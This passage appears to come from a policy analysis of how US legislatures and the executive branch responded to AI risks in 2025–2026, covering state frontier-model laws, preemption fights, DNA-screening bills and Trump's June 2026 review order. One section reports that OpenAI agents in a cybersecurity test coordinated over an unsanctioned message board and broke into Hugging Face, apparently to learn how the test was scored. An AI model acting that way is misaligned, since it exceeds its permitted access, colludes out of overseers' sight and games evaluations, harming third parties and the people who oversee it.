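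New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from building, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a statement of its ownership and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement works as a registration rather than a licence, because the act sets no safety test that an applicant could fail. The companies pay for the office that supervises them, so the act avoids the funding problems that cause many laws to fail. The office can also write further rules on reporting and publication, a power that California's law does not give its own agency.

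California has since returned to audits. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which deals with designating independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing audits required by state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software trade association opposed both laws because they would give California its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. The two laws set up the kind of auditing profession that SB 1047's yearly audit would have needed. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* points out that they do not bring back the shutdown duty.

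The legislatures of California and New York voted for the restrictions, but the governors removed them. Party conflict does not explain this, because both governors and the bills' chief sponsors were Democrats. The outcome fits prediction 1 reasonably well, since organised losers defeated scattered winners. Prediction 3 held that restriction has the advantage of needing only one decision, but in both states a single decision was also enough to stop it. Companies with a great deal to lose had only the governor left to persuade.

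### The fight over preemption

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to block them through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

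By November, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to which they could attach preemption of state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). That attempt also failed. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month. Such an order directs federal agencies but does not repeal state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal move since the order, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law. The law firm Cooley advised its clients in March 2026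 that both state laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted.

By then the White House was asking Congress for preemption again. The most serious attempt came in June 2026, in a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It offered the states' defenders much better terms than the 2025 clause had. It would freeze only state laws on AI development, for three years instead of ten, and in exchange the leading developers would undergo an audit twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats, labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of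 state laws* (2026). The draft also included a resilience measure, which would renew until 2035 the 2015 information-sharing law under which companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) treats preemption and the renewal as parts of one package.

Congress's repeated failure to ban state AI regulation has protected the state laws. Such a ban would have to pass both the House and the Senate, as would a ban on superintelligence, and so far neither has. States can also preempt local rules. California's SB 53 overrides any rule on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that a city or county in the state has adopted since the start of 2025.

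### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been using an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

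The OpenAI hack was a focusing event in Birkland's sense. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that by 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI's chief executive sixteen questions about the hack, ahead of a subcommittee investigation.

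Alarm spread more widely in Congress about seven weeks later, after a different event. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). The effects of the two events are hard to separate. Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal cited the agent attacks when they demanded a vote on their own bill, but they did so a week after Coxon's post, when many more people were paying attention.

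The proposals came from across the range between oversight and prevention:

| Proposal | Kind | Sponsors | What it would do | Furthest stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill-switch bill | Prevention | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require an off switch in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Introduced |
| Testing bill | Oversight | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced |
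| FRONTIER Act | Oversight, with preemption | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require public safety frameworks; freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced |
| Senate leadership talks | Not settled in public | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Set "guardrails", with no text released by mid-September | Under negotiation when last reported, in September |
| Superintelligence ban | Prevention | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI development | Introduced |

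The talks among Amy Klobuchar, John Thune and Ted Cruz looked the most likely to produce a law, because Thune leads the Senate majority and Cruz chairs the committee that would handle the bill. People close to the talks described them to the news site Semafor as the only realistic chance before the November election. An earlier version of the bill, by Thune and Klobuchar, passed committee in the previous Congress. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Thune was unsure the bill would get "any traction" and that his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote.

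The ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the strictest of the five. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) describes it as covering systems with listed "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence itself. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Strict bills can still attract both parties. The kill-switch bill, which would let a federal department turn off a company's product, has a Republican co-sponsor from Texas.

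None of this produced a law before the election. The House had only four working days left when Coxon resigned, and Speaker Mike Johnson used none of them for a general AI bill. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee in December. The bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

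Prediction 5 was that incidents open short windows for proposals that are ready. Most of these proposals were: Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs in 2025, the Obernolte–Trahan draft was a month old, and Lieu and Moran's off switch had a precedent in SB 1047. The attack and the resignation made more legislators want to act. As with Three Mile Island in Birkland's study, the harm was hard to see and the politics were already divided. So far the results have been letters, bills and new groups of legislators.

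One of those groups is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran launched in December with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. It would be the first in Congress to concentrate on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Lieu has also asked his party's leaders for a select committee on AI, and Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers, modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. A caucus can't pass legislation by itself, but it costs companies nothing and doesn't need the president's signature, which may be why it appeared first.

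### What opponents and supporters say

Johnson's plainest reason was competition with China. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", he told reporters, "because then we will lose our edge to China". This is the collective-action problem described in prediction 2, and it is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar pause. It is a much weaker objection to the testing bill, which would let American companies keep training models. Johnson nevertheless opposed federal action in general, so he was applying the argument to proposals for which it was barely relevant.

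Supporters of restraint answer the China argument in two ways. Slotkin points out that the United States has put limits on a dangerous new technology before, with nuclear power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would accept a verifiable global pause but thinks one is unlikely. He proposes instead that democracies slow their own progress through regulation while export controls and better laboratory security hold China back. His plan depends on those controls working well enough to give the democracies time, which is a demanding requirement.

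Many opponents also thought legislation unnecessary. Johnson believed the companies could police themselves, and slow down if they wanted to. Tillis rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax", but he too wanted industry to design the rules first, after which Congress could write some into law. Hawley and Blumenthal replied that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". California's legislature had reached the same view in SB 53, finding that the major developers had already adopted voluntary safety frameworks but that their reporting was too uneven to protect the public.

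Trump argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Hawley, who was demanding a vote, responded mildly that he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally and wanted to make sure it would continue.

Both supporters and opponents of regulation make the innovation argument. Moran, who wants a kill switch in every powerful model, also wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Whitesides rejected the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, and offered his caucus as a place for "targeted" measures. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for more, including strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding the states with anything weaker.

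A few members doubted the effort, for opposite reasons. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican from Kentucky, predicted that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it", because technology executives pay for campaigns and write the laws that regulate them.

### Data centres as a possible exception

Legislators have been more willing to restrict data centres than to restrict AI development directly. In the last week of New York's 2026 session, both chambers introduced and passed a moratorium on data centres, by 102 votes to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). The bill combined parts of several others that members had debated during the year.

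The moratorium's legal status is less clear than the votes on it. A video caption attached to Baeza Garcia's July article mentions a one-year ban on AI construction by Hochul, which suggests that some kind of pause went ahead. But the caption is poor evidence of whether she signed this bill, negotiated a weaker one or acted on her own authority. On the five-stage scale, the moratorium has therefore certainly advanced and may have been enacted. The votes are also weak evidence that construction limits are easier to enact than deployment bans, because the same legislature passed RAISE's deployment ban. The evidence would be much stronger if the governor refused that ban but accepted the moratorium.

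Local governments can act without a governor. St. Charles, a city in Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centres in August 2025.

There is good reason to expect limits on construction to do better than limits on models. A release ban spreads its benefit over the whole public, protecting them from something that may never happen. A construction ban protects people who live near a site or share its electricity grid, and they can see the building plans and their own bills. In Wilson's terms, this shifts the issue from entrepreneurial politics to interest-group politics, with organised groups on both sides. Supporters can also claim credit for a visible result, the building that did not go up, which mostly removes the problem of invisible success in prediction 4.

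Data-centre moratoria are weak evidence about the prospects of prevention measures, because they limit where companies build computing capacity but not what companies train or release using capacity elsewhere. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a social media post in which Trump complained that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. If he is right about the cause, a local ban can move a data centre without slowing AI. Moratoria would restrain development much only if many places adopted them at once and the industry ran short of sites.

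In Congress, Johnson also planned a floor vote on a narrow data-centre measure during the September session, which ended without a general AI bill. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called the only plausible action before the election, an effort to control what AI adds to household electricity costs, "relatively toothless".

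## How did US legislatures respond to proposals to harden society against AI harms?

Resilience proposals in Congress have mostly had sponsors from both parties and few declared opponents, but few have become law. The clearest success is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including images made with AI. A bill to require screening of DNA orders had support from much of the industry it would regulate but had not become law by mid-November 2026. Proposals that needed funding did worse, and some of the agencies that would carry them out faced cuts.

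### The gene-synthesis bill

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the Senate on 29 January 2026. The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. In their announcement, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), they presented the bill as a way to protect American biotechnology from both "bad actors" and outdated federal policies.

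The bill is a useful test because it is a real mandate. A later version, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the Commerce Department one year to write regulations. They would cover companies that sell synthetic DNA and companies that make or resell benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. These companies would have to:

- check each order against a government list of dangerous sequences, which officials could expand quickly when a new threat appeared;
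- verify that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate purpose;
- take part in a shared system for detecting split orders, in which a customer buys harmless-looking pieces from several suppliers and joins them later;
- undergo audits, including surprise tests in which someone tries to order a dangerous sequence.

A company that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, the Senate bill's maximum fines would be $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. That is less than the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53, but DNA suppliers are much smaller than the AI developers with the heaviest duties under that law. For a supplier with $50 million in annual revenue, a $750,000 fine would be 1.5 percent of revenue.

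The bill also addresses the wider system of oversight by requiring a White House assessment within 90 days. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, welcomed this requirement because the United States lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks. The July version of the bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader strategy.

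### Who wants screening, and who might not

Many of the companies that would have to comply with a screening mandate support it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, joined AI companies and scientists in signing the 2026 open letter to Congress in favour of a mandate. They have a commercial reason to support it, because companies that already screen bear a cost that their less careful competitors avoid, and a universal rule would remove that advantage.

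In Wilson's terms, this moves the bill from entrepreneurial towards client politics, because part of the regulated industry expects to gain. It also raises the most obvious objection, regulatory capture, in which established companies use a rule to burden smaller rivals. ARI argues instead that a uniform standard protects competition, and it expects the costs to be modest. It cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for each £1 spent. Open-source screening software also makes compliance cheaper for small companies, although it does not check customers.

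Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the bill's momentum to shared national-security concerns, industry support and biosecurity incidents. The obstacles Hopkins discusses are limits on jurisdiction, gridlock in Congress, the risk of capture and the difficulty of keeping rules up to date, but not a powerful lobby against screening. Some small suppliers and their customers may still object privately because the law would raise their costs, but hidden opposition is not necessary to explain the bill's slow progress.

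### Four attempts in one year

Supporters tried several routes through Congress in 2026, and the version that asked nothing of DNA companies got furthest.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Screening by DNA companies | Furthest stage by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, January | Cotton (R), Klobuchar (D) | Mandatory | Introduced |
| Senate defence-bill amendment, July | Young (R), Padilla (D), Cotton (R), Klobuchar (D), Fetterman (D), Budd (R) | Mandatory | Introduced |
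| H.R. 3029, passed in July | Salinas (D), McCormick (R) | Voluntary | Advanced: passed the House |
| H.R. 10197, August | Members of both parties | Mandatory | Introduced |

The July amendment would have added the American Biotechnology Competitiveness Act, a larger package that opened with the screening mandate, to the annual defence bill. Its six sponsors were evenly split between the parties. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", meaning it was on file and available for a vote. More than a hundred amendments appear in the same day's record, so filing an amendment is weak evidence that it will succeed.

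A week later the House passed H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, to research better screening methods and bring companies, universities and nonprofits together to agree on best practices. The debate took a few minutes, and nobody spoke against the bill or asked for a recorded vote (Congressional Record, 2026).

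Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who managed the bill on the floor, reassured members that it "does not create a new regulatory regime". The summary from his House Science Committee, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Andrea Salinas, the bill's Oregon sponsor, noted that Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, operates in her district and said the standards would help businesses grow. This is close to pure client politics, because an identifiable industry gets free technical help and taxpayers would hardly notice the bill's $5 million a year.

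Even this bill passed only one chamber. BillTrack50 records that the Senate received it on 21 July and sent it to the Commerce Committee, which already had the Cotton–Klobuchar bill. H.R. 10197 went to a different House committee, Energy and Commerce, on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197*. A mandate therefore needs agreement among committees that had no part in passing the voluntary bill.

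On 5 November the White House issued a DNA screening policy that binds people and institutions with federal life-science funding. A week later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, pointed out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy does not cover privately funded buyers and that a future administration can revise it. The organisation wants the two bills that would make screening mandatory to be merged and enacted early in the next Congress. That timetable is ambitious because both bills will lapse in January.

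The executive policy could help the bill pass by giving Congress a working system to extend, but it could also hurt the bill's chances if legislators feel the problem has been dealt with.

### What the delay costs

If Congress enacted the mandate in March 2027 and the Commerce Department met its deadline, the regulations would appear in March 2028, about 26 months after Cotton and Klobuchar introduced their bill. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that Chinese and open-weight models trail the American frontier by around eight months. At that pace, a dangerous capability that first appeared on the day the bill was introduced would have spread widely long before the regulations took effect. The adaptation buffer is useful only if the government prepares in advance or acts faster than this.

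Screening can also become less effective while Congress waits. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes two changes over six months. New techniques let scientists assemble genomes from very short pieces of DNA, so checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. AI agents may also find ways around many current screening methods. All three writers work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that has long championed screening, so they have more reason than most to defend it. They remain optimistic about better tools but say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped being robust.

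The bill allows for some of this by having officials regularly update the list of dangerous sequences. But it has to be enacted first, and a mandate that would have been strong in 2024 might be only moderately useful by 2028.

### Why the defence bill carries so much

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than six decades. Most bills need their own floor time in each chamber, which party leaders ration, but an amendment to the defence bill uses time already set aside. Members who dislike the amendment must also weigh their objections against the bill's provisions for military pay and equipment. The defence bill is therefore well suited to measures that have broad support but no group pressing urgently for them.

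The act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, did contain hardening provisions. It required the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI systems it buys and a department-wide policy on protecting those systems from attack. It also set up a committee to plan for the military effects of much more advanced AI. These measures protect the armed forces and their suppliers, but they don't directly help civilian institutions such as hospitals and town water utilities.

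The bills for fiscal 2027 attracted a wider set of proposals. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, lists thirteen House amendments in *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*. Most would help the biotechnology industry with research centres, factories, investment or training, and none would make DNA companies screen orders. Two would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protect biotechnology plants and genetic databases as critical infrastructure. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was the only listed sponsor of both, while most of the industry-building amendments had sponsors from both parties.

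Protecting biotechnology later gained support. Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*, reports that a bipartisan group from both chambers introduced legislation in September to improve the biotechnology industry's cyber defences. Like the DNA mandate, this legislation is at the first stage.

Legislators also attach prevention measures to must-pass bills. Fist and colleagues say the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment sold to China, is slated for inclusion in the fiscal 2027 bill. Because the act restrains China, it avoids the usual objection that prevention measures would make the US lose to China.

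An amendment by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, combined resilience and prevention. It would protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they share information about dangerous models, such as one that might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies could also agree to delay a model's release if they first notified the attorney general. The Senate did not adopt this amendment either. A national-security purpose evidently makes both resilience and prevention easier to propose, and the choice of bill to amend gives resilience no special advantage.

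The annual defence act authorises programmes, meaning it permits them and recommends funding amounts, but separate appropriations acts provide the money. H.R. 3029 would also depend on separate appropriations. Its $5 million a year would come out of sums already authorised for NIST, so the bill would direct some of NIST's work without authorising a larger budget for the agency.

Passing an authorisation also does not ensure that anyone uses it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that lawmakers were worried that the Pentagon had not used flexible powers Congress had granted in recent years.

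### What advocates asked for, and what agencies got

The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, wants at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank close to the Trump administration, recommended $50–100 million. Support for a larger CAISI thus crosses some of the usual political divisions. In fiscal 2024, however, Congress set aside at most $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, about an eighth of what the Institute for Progress now considers the minimum.

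CAISI mainly does oversight work, and the health and cyber agencies that could act on its findings have also had funding problems. The administration's fiscal 2026 budget request sought to cut CISA by about $495 million, roughly a sixth of its budget. House appropriators backed a much smaller cut of about $135 million. Congress can soften a president's proposal, but in this case the dispute was over the size of the cut. CISA also lost around a third of its staff during 2025.

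The 2021 infrastructure law gave state and local governments $1 billion in cybersecurity grants over four years, which showed that Congress will pay for hardening at scale. Funding fell from $400 million in the second year to $100 million in the last. Congress let the programme's authority lapse at the end of September 2025, then revived it with a short extension. On the day it lapsed, CISA also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had warned local governments about attacks at little or no charge. No organised group had campaigned against the grants. They depended on a large law passed during the pandemic, and few members had a strong reason to replace the money when it ran out.

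Fist and colleagues want the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to spend $80 million a year on early warning of pathogens. The agency would add metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, to its existing tests of travellers, wastewater and patients, so that it could find a virus nobody knew to look for. But in its fiscal 2026 request, the administration proposed cutting national wastewater monitoring from about $125 million to $25 million, a reduction larger than the planned annual cost of the whole new system.

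Predictions 1 and 3 differed on subsidised hardening. The enactment of the cyber grants supports prediction 1, since local governments and contractors wanted the money and taxpayers hardly noticed. What happened afterwards fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account better. Congress has to renew a resilience programme every year or two, and the programme can lapse simply because Congress is busy with something else. A restriction on AI developers would remain law until repealed, although enforcing it would still need funding.

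### The wider list of proposals

The Institute for Progress's resilience plans go well beyond those two budget lines. In cybersecurity, "Operation Patchlight" would be a three-year national effort to use frontier AI models to find and fix flaws in widely used software. The "Great Refactor" would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents entire types of security flaws. Other proposals would help internet and cloud companies track attacks together, or improve security at the companies whose stolen passwords give intruders access to thousands of other companies.

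Some of the biological proposals amount to civil defence. The government would stockpile respirators and drugs, keep vaccine factories ready to start production and promise in advance to buy antivirals that work against many viruses. It would also run large trials of ultraviolet light and airborne vapours for cleaning indoor air, and Congress would give building owners incentives to install whatever worked.

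Fist and colleagues chose proposals that impose low costs or bring clear benefits even if fears about AI prove exaggerated. Their list is therefore attractive to a cautious legislator, but it cannot show how expensive resilience measures would fare. Philanthropists could fund parts of the list, and agencies could start several items without a new law. The expensive items, such as permanent factory capacity, need years of appropriations for equipment that everyone hopes will never be needed. Prediction 4 applies most directly to these items, because the spending would look wasteful even if it succeeded.

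Legislators have proposed many bills. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has a fifteen-page appendix of legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. Legislators can introduce a bill with almost no effort, so a long list mainly shows that they think the subject is worth being associated with.

### A resilience law that passed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act met very little resistance in Congress. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Klobuchar sponsored it. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May. Two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri, voted against it.

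The act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so, whether the image is real or computer-generated. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't comply.

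This law is a resilience measure because it does not regulate the models that generate the images. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, its criminal penalty is avoidance and its removal duty is remedy. The law is also coercive and makes a private industry pay for compliance, so its success in Congress cannot be explained by a lack of obligations.

Several things made the Take It Down Act easier to pass than the DNA mandate. The harm had already happened to people who could describe it, including teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill. Large platforms such as Meta and Snap endorsed it, and most already had some process for removing images. The duty to remove them applied to every platform, so compliance put none at a disadvantage. Few legislators wanted to be seen defending the conduct the act punished.

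Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe, because 48 hours leaves little time to check a complaint and the act has few safeguards against false ones. Their argument was serious, but hardly any legislators voted with them. If the commission now pursues platforms aggressively, wrongful removals will probably increase. If it does little, victims' right to removal will depend on each platform's goodwill. The act provided no dedicated money for policing platforms or handling disputes over removals.

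### Preparing workers

Congress has done less about another AI harm, job losses. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Mark Warner (D-Virginia) introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department how many jobs they had cut, created or left unfilled because of AI. This oversight of employers would help officials see a problem coming, but it would not retrain workers or replace lost wages.

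Measures that helped workers displaced by AI would be true remedies, but they would be much more expensive than measures that did not. The history of Trade Adjustment Assistance gives little encouragement. This programme, which had existed in some form since 1962, paid for training and extra income for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Congress let its authority to accept new workers lapse in July 2022, largely because of disputes over wider trade policy. Helping displaced workers had been popular in principle, but the programme depended on a bargain between supporters of freer trade and people worried about its effects. Help for workers displaced by AI might need a similar bargain, perhaps one in which the companies selling AI paid part of the cost.

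### Bipartisan is not the same as easy

The record supports the claim that resilience has bipartisan support. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes bipartisan congressional action on screening as rare in the current political environment. But bipartisanship does not clearly distinguish resilience measures from restrictions on AI, since the kill-switch bill, the testing bill and the FRONTIER Act also had sponsors from both parties. It seems normal for a Republican and a Democrat to introduce bills on advanced AI together, whatever the kind of bill.

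The claim that these measures are politically easy is harder to defend. A measure may have no declared opponent because it asks too little to provoke a fight, or because it has not advanced far enough for opponents to need one. H.R. 3029 asks little. Its passage by voice vote is good evidence that the House accepts voluntary standards, but almost no evidence of how many members would vote for inspections and fines. The mandatory bills have not advanced far enough. Neither chamber has held a floor vote on them, so both their support and their opposition remain largely untested.

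The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law with legal duties and penalties attached, which suggests that a forceful resilience measure can succeed when victims are visible and the affected companies can accept the cost of complying. DNA screening meets the second condition for many suppliers, but so far it has no visible victims. The proposed release bans in California and New York met neither condition, yet both passed their legislatures, while the DNA screening mandate has not passed either chamber of Congress. State legislatures and Congress work too differently for this to establish which kind of measure is easier to pass. It does show that consensus is a poor guide to which bills advance, because legislative leaders can ignore a measure that nobody is fighting over.

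## Which measures did the US executive branch adopt?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, by letter, to withdraw its two most capable models from every customer in the world. No American legislature has imposed a restriction nearly as severe. The Trump administration also ordered agencies to harden computer systems and speed up the move to new encryption, but gave them little new money to do it. Prediction 3 was that a president would find restriction easier than resilience, because restriction needs few partners and no new budget. The evidence supports this well for informal restrictions but less well for formal ones, because in spring 2026 the White House considered requiring companies to get approval for new models and then ruled it out.

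### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 consisted mostly of oversight and support for AI work. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) describes how the order used the Defense Production Act to require companies building especially large models to tell the government about their training, cybersecurity and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

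The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 was stricter and lasted an even shorter time. It required export licences for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) quotes the department's reason, that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

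Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mainly a programme for building AI faster. It also recommended several hardening measures to agencies but provided no funding for them.

| Recommendation | Nearest result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make institutions with federal research funding buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers | The White House issued a screening policy for federally funded life science in November 2026 |
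| Set up a centre to share warnings about AI threats with operators of critical infrastructure | Trump ordered the Treasury to form an overlapping clearinghouse in June 2026 |
| Build AI into federal standards and playbooks for incident response | Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face |
| Test frontier models for national-security risks | CAISI extended voluntary testing to more companies in May 2026 |

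The DNA policy took more than fifteen months, although a president can attach conditions to research grants without a new law. The clearinghouse was due by 2 July 2026, but an order to form one is weak evidence that it works. Outside groups did much of the visible response work after the year's best-known AI incident, though agencies may have quietly revised their incident-response playbooks. The clearest progress was in testing, which is a form of oversight rather than hardening. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI had offered CAISI their models since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in early May.

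### Mythos and the June order

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead gave it to selected organisations, and later to the federal government, so that they could prepare. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) cites a British government test in which Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

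The administration first responded with requests. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that officials stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access. Leicht also traces the White House's interest partly to small banks, whose worries about cyberattacks had reached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Officials then discussed a formal approval system. In May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on television that future models might be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted by the advocacy group Encode. Trump pulled an early draft of the order that month, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* lists the length of the draft's review period among his reasons. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the period fell from 90 days to 30 as a compromise between officials concerned with national security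 and officials opposed to regulation.

Trump signed the final order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It created a voluntary review with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered".
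3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare.

The same section denies that it authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

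The order set equally short deadlines for its hardening tasks. Within 30 days, CISA had to issue directives for protecting civilian agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury's clearinghouse was meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Budget officials had to look for existing grants that could fund AI tools for detecting such flaws.

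None of these measures came with new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funds for the clearinghouse, and that it was unclear how agencies would pay for the tools promised to states and localities. In May, Ball and Frazier had suggested using a federal fund that lets CISA help public and private bodies when a serious cyber incident is imminent, but Trump's order does not mention it. The executive branch could order resilience measures as quickly as restrictions, but carrying them out also required a budget and the cooperation of thousands of hospitals and utilities.

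### The Fable directive

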